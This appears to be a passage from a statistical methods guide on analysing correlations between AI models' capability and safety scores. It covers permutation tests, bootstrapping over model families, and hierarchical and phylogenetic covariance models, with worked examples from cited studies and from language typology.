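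An analyst can check how a method behaves on a particular panel with a placebo test, which MacKinnon and colleagues describe for regressions. For a safety panel, the analyst would generate random capability scores that are similar within model families, test whether they correlate with the real safety scores, and repeat this thousands of times. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant correlation about 5% of the time. If it finds one 15% of the time, its p-values on the real data are too small.

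### The smallest possible p-value

For a very small panel, a computer can try every possible ordering instead of sampling random shuffles. This gives an exact p-value without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. The test still assumes that all orderings are equally likely when there is no relation.

The count that gave Mistral's four models a minimum p-value of 0.083 works for any panel without ties. The safety scores of n models can fall in n! orders, and only two of these, the capability order and its reverse, give a perfect correlation. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

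2/n!.

The smallest p-value that a two-sided permutation test of a rank correlation can give is 0.33 for three models, 0.017 for five and 0.0004 for seven, so a panel needs at least five models to reach significance at the 5% level. Ties raise this minimum. If two of five models have the same capability score, swapping their safety scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so four of the 120 possible orders give the strongest correlation, positive or negative, and the minimum is 0.033.

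Merrill and colleagues use permutation tests to check whether more capable models make worse long-range forecasts even within one developer's models. Across Anthropic's five models, the correlation between capability and accuracy is −0.82. The exact p-value is 0.13, because 16 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least as strong. A perfect ordering would have given 0.033, which is the lowest p-value possible here because two of the five models have the same published capability score. Merrill and colleagues are therefore wrong to call 0.13 the "natural floor" for five models, and the result is weak evidence for their claim.

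Their OpenAI result is more convincing, with a correlation of −0.80 across ten models and a p-value of 0.008. Ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they estimated the p-value from 200,000 random shuffles.

Shuffling within developers could also help with mixed panels. For the 19 models with AgentHarm scores, an analyst could shuffle jailbreak residuals only among models from the same developer. That allows 6! × 3! × 3! × 2! × 2! = 103,680 arrangements, enough that the minimum p-value would not be a problem. But this would test only the relation within developers, and the three developers with one model each would contribute nothing.

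### How studies in 2026 handle related models

Recent studies differ most in what they count as an independent observation.

| Study | Panel | Independent unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 models | 31 model families | Bootstrap |
| Merrill and colleagues | 26 to 29 models | Single models | Bootstrap, plus permutation tests within developers |
| Li and colleagues | 14 models | Seven family averages | Exact permutation test |
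| Wang and colleagues | 19 models (AgentHarm–jailbreak) | Single models for the p-value, eight developers for the interval | Permutation test and bootstrap |

Desai and colleagues are in the best position because their 31 families are enough to avoid the worst small-sample problems. They resample the families 5,000 times to test whether a benchmark belongs with a different concept, such as BBQ with reasoning instead of bias. They separately bootstrap the questions for their analysis of individual answers.

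Merrill and colleagues tested 28 models on about 330 questions at each forecasting horizon, which gives more than 9,000 model-question pairs per horizon. They correctly treat the sample size for the correlation as 28 rather than 9,000. At the longest horizon, the correlation between capability and accuracy across all six kinds of quantity is −0.42, with an interval of −0.72 to −0.02 from 10,000 resamples of the models.

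That interval barely excludes zero, and the 28 models include near-duplicates. Two of the Mistral names refer to the same model, and some Grok entries differ only in whether reasoning is switched on. Merrill and colleagues therefore grouped the panel into 16 releases and kept the most capable model from each. The correlation strengthened to −0.68 (p = 0.004), so the duplicates did not create the original correlation. It was also negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per release. These selections test the choice of model within each release, but they all contain the same 16 releases, so they don't show how the correlation would vary with other releases. With one model from each of the seven developers, the correlation was −0.54 and no longer significant (p = 0.22).

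Li and colleagues average the scores within each family before computing their main correlation, so the six Qwen models don't count as six independent observations. The correlation across the seven family averages is 0.893. With seven untied families, 62 of the 5,040 possible orders give a correlation at least that strong, so the p-value is 0.0123.

Averaging the models within each family is simple and gives a valid test if the families are independent, but it discards a lot of information. The individual Qwen models lost between 5% and 48% of their correct majorities in debate, and the average doesn't show this range. Averaging also gives a family with one model the same weight as a family with six. The smaller sample makes it difficult to adjust for other variables. After Li and colleagues adjusted for initial accuracy, the correlation was still 0.767, but the p-value rose to 0.088.

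Li and colleagues also report that removing Meta and Qwen makes the correlation perfect, with a p-value of 0.017, the smallest possible for five families. In the full data, only Phi, Qwen and Meta are out of order, and removing Meta alone is enough to put the remaining families in order. A p-value calculated after removing the exceptions is much too small, and Li and colleagues rightly call this check descriptive.

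### What resampling cannot repair

Resampling can't correct faults in the original data. In the debate study, four of the Qwen models ran with reasoning switched on, and most of their responses stopped before giving a final answer. The software then guessed the answer from the unfinished text. When Li and colleagues reran these models with reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B lost 3% of correct majorities instead of 48%. The correlation across the 14 models fell from 0.86 to 0.62, far below the measurement-error interval of 0.78 to 0.89. That interval allowed for random error in the rates, but not for a procedure that measured the wrong thing. The correlation across family averages rose only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.93.

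A biased capability score has the same effect. If noise in the score produces a partial correlation of 0.26 when the true value is zero, the resampled correlations will centre on roughly 0.26, however many models the panel contains. The analyst has to correct the bias within each resample, for instance by applying an errors-in-variables formula before calculating the correlation.

Resampling also can't add kinds of models that the panel lacks, including future ones. All 19 models in the AgentHarm analysis completed its tool-use procedure, so no resample includes a model that failed it. Researchers can fill in hypothetical scores to see how much a few missing models might change the correlation, but they would have to test those models to learn their actual scores.

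Analysis choices are harder to account for. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to switch from one jailbreak template to three, and the switch raised the partial correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to 0.72. But the interval of 0.17 to 0.97 was calculated as if the three-template test had been the only option. They planned later stages of the study after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

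Researchers can examine such choices by running every reasonable version of the analysis. Li and colleagues tried 27 combinations of measures and methods on an early panel of nine models. All 27 correlations were positive, with a median of 0.62, so the direction did not depend on which combination they chose. However, the correlations all came from the same nine models, so they are not independent confirmations.

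If a researcher uses a fixed rule to choose which result to report, they can repeat that choice inside the bootstrap. Suppose they try twenty benchmarks and report the one least correlated with capability. They should then search all twenty again in each resample, because a different benchmark may be the least correlated each time. Resampling models only for the benchmark originally chosen would ignore the role of chance in its selection. Informal decisions made while looking at the data can't be repeated this way, so those results need a new panel of models and an analysis plan written before anyone sees the new scores.

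## Hierarchical models that share information across families

Resampling shows how uncertain an estimate is but doesn't improve the estimate. Correlations within single developers rest on too few models to be reliable, while a pooled correlation may not describe any developer well. A hierarchical model compromises by estimating a separate relation between capability and safety for each developer's model family, while assuming that these relations resemble one another. The estimate for a family with little data therefore also draws on data from the other families.

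### A model in three parts

The first part applies the classical error model to both of a model's scores:

X = C + u

Y = S + v

As before, X is measured capability, C is true capability and u is the error. Y, S and v are the same quantities for safety. The analyst supplies the size of the errors, estimated for instance from split halves or repeated runs.

The second part describes how true safety depends on true capability within family f:

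S = a_f + b_f × C + e.

The intercept a_f is the family's safety level at a capability score of zero. The slope b_f is the change in safety per unit of capability. The remainder e is specific to the individual model and includes effects such as that of unusually thorough safety training.

The third part describes how families differ:

a_f ~ Normal(a, σ²)

b_f ~ Normal(b, τ²).

The second line means that the families' slopes follow a bell curve with average b and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, every family has the same slope, and if τ is very large, knowing one family's slope barely helps in estimating another's. Statisticians call a_f and b_f random intercepts and random slopes. The full model usually allows the two to be correlated, and it also needs a distribution for true capability, such as a bell curve around each family's average.

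Fitting the three parts together accounts for both noise and relatedness. If eight models from one family share a high safety level, they raise that family's intercept instead of counting as eight separate pieces of evidence about the slope. The hierarchical model also treats each capability score as a noisy measurement of C, so it corrects for the way noise flattens the slope and widens the intervals to reflect the added uncertainty.

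One trap remains. In the earlier example of developers X, Y and Z, safety falls by 5 points per unit of capability within each developer, but rises by 15 points per unit between the developers' averages. The model above has no separate place for the between-developer relation, so some of it can leak into the average slope b. The remedy is to measure capability from the family average and add that average as a predictor of its own:

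S = a_f + b_f × (C − family average) + g × family average + e.

With these data, b is −5 and g is 15.

### Partial pooling by hand

Suppose that one family's own data give a slope of −0.9 with a standard error of 0.5, in standard deviations of safety per standard deviation of capability. The average slope over families is 0.1, and τ is 0.3. The weight on the family's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26,

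and the partially pooled slope is

0.26 × (−0.9) + 0.74 × 0.1 ≈ −0.16.

The estimate moves most of the way to the average because the family's own data are noisy compared with the real differences between families. If the standard error were 0.1, the family's own estimate would get a weight of 0.9 and the slope would be −0.80.

The answer also depends heavily on τ.

| τ | Weight on the family's own slope | Partially pooled slope | 95% interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
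|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.13 to 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.67 to 0.34 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.62 | −1.45 to 0.21 | 93% |

A developer who wants to know whether its next, larger model will be less safe would find the first row mildly reassuring and the last row worrying, even though both use the same data for the family. The table also treats the average slope and τ as known, so estimates from a real analysis would be less certain than those in any row.

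### Two models built for capability benchmarks

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a large model of this general type to public leaderboard data. They used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. Each family has a level on four underlying skills, which represent mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's skill is

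skill = family level + effect of size + effect of training data + interaction of the two.

Skills then determine benchmark scores through a saturating curve that starts at the score expected from random guessing. The scores vary around the curve according to a beta distribution, which suits numbers between 0 and 1.

Each family has its own random intercept, but all families share the same slopes. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work. Their equation for skill also has no residual term for individual models, so two models in the same family with the same size and amount of training data must have identical skills. That would be a poor assumption for safety, because a developer can train one of them to refuse far more than the other.

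Cai and colleagues tested their predictions on AI models left out of the fitting, mostly the larger members of well-known families. The average error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for a formula based only on training compute and 4.8 for the same formula with a separate intercept for each family. Knowing the family evidently helps a lot, but the more elaborate structure did not improve prediction. They defend that structure as easier to interpret. It also produces prediction intervals, and nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores.

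The structured capabilities model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* accounts for measurement error rather than model families. Kearns fitted it to data from 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that early language models did poorly on. It includes five underlying capabilities, each of which depends on the logarithm of model size, and a separate error term for each task.

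The model fits well by the usual criteria, with a comparative fit index of 0.978, where 0.95 counts as excellent. A version without model size fits slightly better on that index (0.984) but worse on two criteria that penalise complexity. The leading factor explained 72% of the shared variance in a model with neither a size term nor a logit transformation. Adding the transformation alone reduced this to 41%, and it was still 41% when size was added too. The results therefore don't support Kearns's argument that including size shows the dominant "general ability" factor to be an illusion.

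Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, using the lowest 80% of its scores to learn how the task related to the five capabilities, and predicting the top 20%. The mean squared error, on the transformed scale, averaged 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The advantage over principal components was not significant (p = 0.64), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it. The analysis also has no family term, so it treats 4,395 models as independent, although their leaderboard covers only 64 architectures.

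Both studies are about capability. BIG-Bench Hard does not assess safety, and Kearns leaves safety benchmarks to future work. Cai and colleagues include TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues count as a safety benchmark, but only as one of twelve leaderboard scores. Cai and colleagues' model predicted TruthfulQA scores with an error of 9.9 points, compared with 4.1 for the simple formula with family intercepts. The safety studies by Desai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues use bootstraps and permutation tests rather than hierarchical models.

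To apply either model to a safety panel, an analyst would need each AI model's parameter count, and the model of Cai and colleagues also requires the amount of training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither figure for their leading models, so the analyst would have to use a capability score in place of size, which brings measurement error back into the predictor.

### Covariance from a family tree

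A random intercept treats all members of a family as equally related, whereas methods from evolutionary biology can account for some being more closely related than others. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent observations, because close relatives inherit similar traits from a common ancestor. He proposed analysing the differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree, since changes along separate branches are independent if traits drift at random. An equivalent approach keeps the original trait values and gives each pair of species a covariance proportional to their shared evolutionary history.

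Linguists have the same problem with languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, assumes that a trait drifts at random but is always pulled back towards a long-run average. The covariance between two languages is then

covariance = V × e^(−λt),

where V is the trait's long-run variance, t is the distance between the languages along the branches of the tree, and λ is the strength of the pull. (This λ has nothing to do with reliability.) If λ is 0.5, two languages at a distance of 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and two at a distance of 4 have one of 0.14.

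Jäger tried three models on two questions. The first is whether languages that use prefixes also tend to put prepositions before nouns rather than postpositions after them. The second is whether languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds.

| Model | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent languages | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
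| Families: correlation between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
| Families: correlation within families | 0.504 (−0.671 to 0.983) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Families and tree: correlation between families | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) |
| Families and tree: correlation of changes along the branches | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

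When the model allowed for language families, the link between prefixes and prepositions was clear between families but almost completely undetermined within them. Even 422 languages were too few to estimate the link within families, partly because each language supplies only one crude observation per trait (one of five levels for prefixes, and yes or no for prepositions). Adding information from the tree about which languages separated recently narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero, so this result depends on having a reasonable tree.

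The pooled correlation of 0.39 between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds comes entirely from differences between language families. Jäger concludes that a third factor explains it, probably geography combined with historical accident. Differences in developer policy could likewise produce a safety–capability correlation between model families but not within them. However, it took data from over a thousand languages to rule out a substantial correlation within language families.

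### Do AI models form a tree?

A tree describes the ancestry of some models well. A developer trains a base model and fine-tunes it into a chat model, which other people then fine-tune further. Each fine-tuned model has one parent, and its date is usually known, whereas linguists don't have such dates for most languages.

Other models have several parents. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, so a model can inherit behaviour from a rival company's model without sharing any weights. Developers can also apply the same fine-tuning recipe to models from different families. Cai and colleagues' data include versions of a fine-tune called Dolphin built on Llama 3, Yi 1.5, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Dolphin on Yi is related to other Yi models through its base and to Dolphin on Llama through its recipe, but the analysis treats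 it as a separate family, independent of both. Jäger acknowledges a similar gap for languages, which borrow from their neighbours as well as inheriting from their ancestors.

A covariance model doesn't need a tree. An analyst can add up several kinds of relatedness:

covariance of two models = (base variance, if they share a base) + (recipe variance, if they share a recipe) + (developer variance, if they share a developer).

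A merged model can belong partly to each parent's family. If it mixes two unrelated lineages equally, and its behaviour is the average of theirs, it will correlate at 0.71 with each. Its behaviour may not be a simple average, though, and each extra kind of relatedness adds another variance to estimate from the panel.

A further difficulty is that a tiny change to a model can greatly change its safety. The same dataset contains several models labelled "abliterated", meaning that someone edited the weights to suppress refusals. Such a model has almost the same ability and ancestry as its parent, but may comply with requests that the parent refuses. A covariance that depends on distance along the tree would predict similar safety scores for the two. The tree that suits capability may therefore not suit safety, and an analyst should estimate the strength of inheritance separately for each.

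Hidden relationships are harder to deal with, since companies seldom disclose distillation. A tree inferred from models' outputs, like the one in *PhyloLM*, could reveal some of them, but it would be uncertain. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, accounted for this kind of uncertainty by drawing 1,000 plausible trees for each language family and averaging over them.

### What eight families can support

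The calculation for the family with a slope of −0.9 treated τ as known. In practice the analyst has to estimate τ, and the number of families limits how well they can do so.

Suppose eight families each have a slope estimate with a standard error of 0.5, and the estimates average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.58. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the best guess for τ is √(0.58² − 0.5²), or about 0.3. But the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to 1.1, which covers every row of the earlier table. With 31 such families, the interval would be 0 to 0.6, and with 170 it would be 0.17 to 0.42.

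When the data provide so little information about τ, its estimate depends heavily on the prior, the distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The next table gives the partially pooled slope for the same family under four priors. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero.

| Prior for τ | Partially pooled slope |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.06 |
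| Half-normal, scale 0.3 | −0.09 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | −0.23 |
| Log-normal with a median of 1 | −0.30 |

All four rows use the same data from the eight families. Jäger uses the log-normal prior for differences between language families, where data from hundreds of languages limit the prior's influence. On a panel with eight developers, an analyst could get a positive or negative result depending on which prior they chose.

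Eight families is also an optimistic count, because a family with one model provides no information about its own slope. Databricks has only one model on Ren and colleagues' chat panel, so the hierarchical model would give it a slope close to the average. Three more of the eight developers have two models each. Two points fix a line but leave no scatter from which to estimate its error, so the hierarchical model must estimate that error from other families. The two Yi models are also close in capability, so their slope would have about five times the standard error of the slope for Alibaba's eight. Large collections have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues used 285 models in 170 families, so at least 55 of those families must contain only one model.

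Families with only one model are still worth including because they help to estimate the spread of safety levels and the relation between safety and capability across families. For a similar reason, Jäger and Wahle keep 81 languages without relatives in their sample of 1,626, treating each as a tree with a single leaf. Each of these languages is one outcome of the process that shapes all languages, but it doesn't show how traits change within a family.

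Measurement error is a separate problem that adding more families would not solve. Suppose measured safety rises by 0.40 for each unit of measured capability. The true slope could be 0.40 if the capability score is perfectly reliable, 0.50 if its reliability is 0.8, or 0.67 if its reliability is 0.6. With one capability score per model and normal distributions, the data cannot distinguish these cases. To estimate the true slope, the analyst must either measure capability more than once, using separate runs or several benchmarks, or assume a reliability. A hierarchical model fitted without this information will still return a slope, but its priors will determine how much of the variation is treated as noise.

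The reliability must also apply within families, because the slopes are estimated from differences between models in the same family. On Ren and colleagues' panel, only 63% of the variance in capability lies within developers. If a capability score had an overall reliability of 0.8, noise would make up 20% of its total variance but 0.20/0.63, or 32%, of its variance within developers. Its reliability for estimating family slopes would then be only 0.68.

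### Checks to report

The simplest check is to refit the model with a narrow and a wide prior for τ and report both sets of results, along with the prior and posterior distributions of τ. If the posterior looks like the prior, the panel has added almost no information about τ. The analyst should also vary the assumed reliability over a realistic range and report how the results change.

A prior can also be unreasonable in ways that are hard to see from its formula. Researchers can check for this by simulating data from the priors alone and comparing the results with real data. Jäger and Wahle simulated 1,000 datasets for each of two models, one in which all language families change according to the same rules and one in which each family has its own. The real data fell well within the range of the shared-rules simulations, but the separate-rules simulations produced much larger differences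 between families than actually exist. For a safety panel, warning signs would include simulated safety scores far outside 0 to 100, or sibling models that often have scores at opposite extremes.

Next, the analyst should test whether the method can recover known values from simulated data with the same structure as the real panel. To do this, they choose an average slope and a τ, simulate scores for the actual number of models per developer, fit the hierarchical model, and repeat the process a few hundred times. Cai and colleagues ran such simulations with 100 to 200 families. Their 95% intervals for the effects of size and training data contained the true values 91% to 100% of the time. For some of the benchmarks' baseline parameters, however, coverage fell as low as 53%, even with 200 families. A similar model may therefore be poorly calibrated with only eight families.

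Predicting a held-out family is the most demanding check. The analyst removes all of one developer's models, fits the hierarchical model to the rest, predicts the missing safety scores from capability, and repeats this for every developer. The predictions should be more accurate than those from a single pooled line, and about 95% of the scores should fall within their 95% intervals. Removing one AI model at a time is a much easier test, because the family's safety level can still be estimated from its other models. According to the appendix to the study by Cai and colleagues, their comparison excluded the test models' whole families. But the best-performing formula relies on family intercepts and would have had no intercept for an excluded family, so it is unclear which kind of test this was.

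Predictions for a new family will often be vague, and they should be. Even if we knew that the average slope was exactly 0.1 and τ was exactly 0.3, 95% of new families would have slopes between −0.49 and 0.69, and more than a third would have negative slopes. More models from the same eight developers could sharpen the estimates for those developers, but would not make the next developer's slope more predictable than this.
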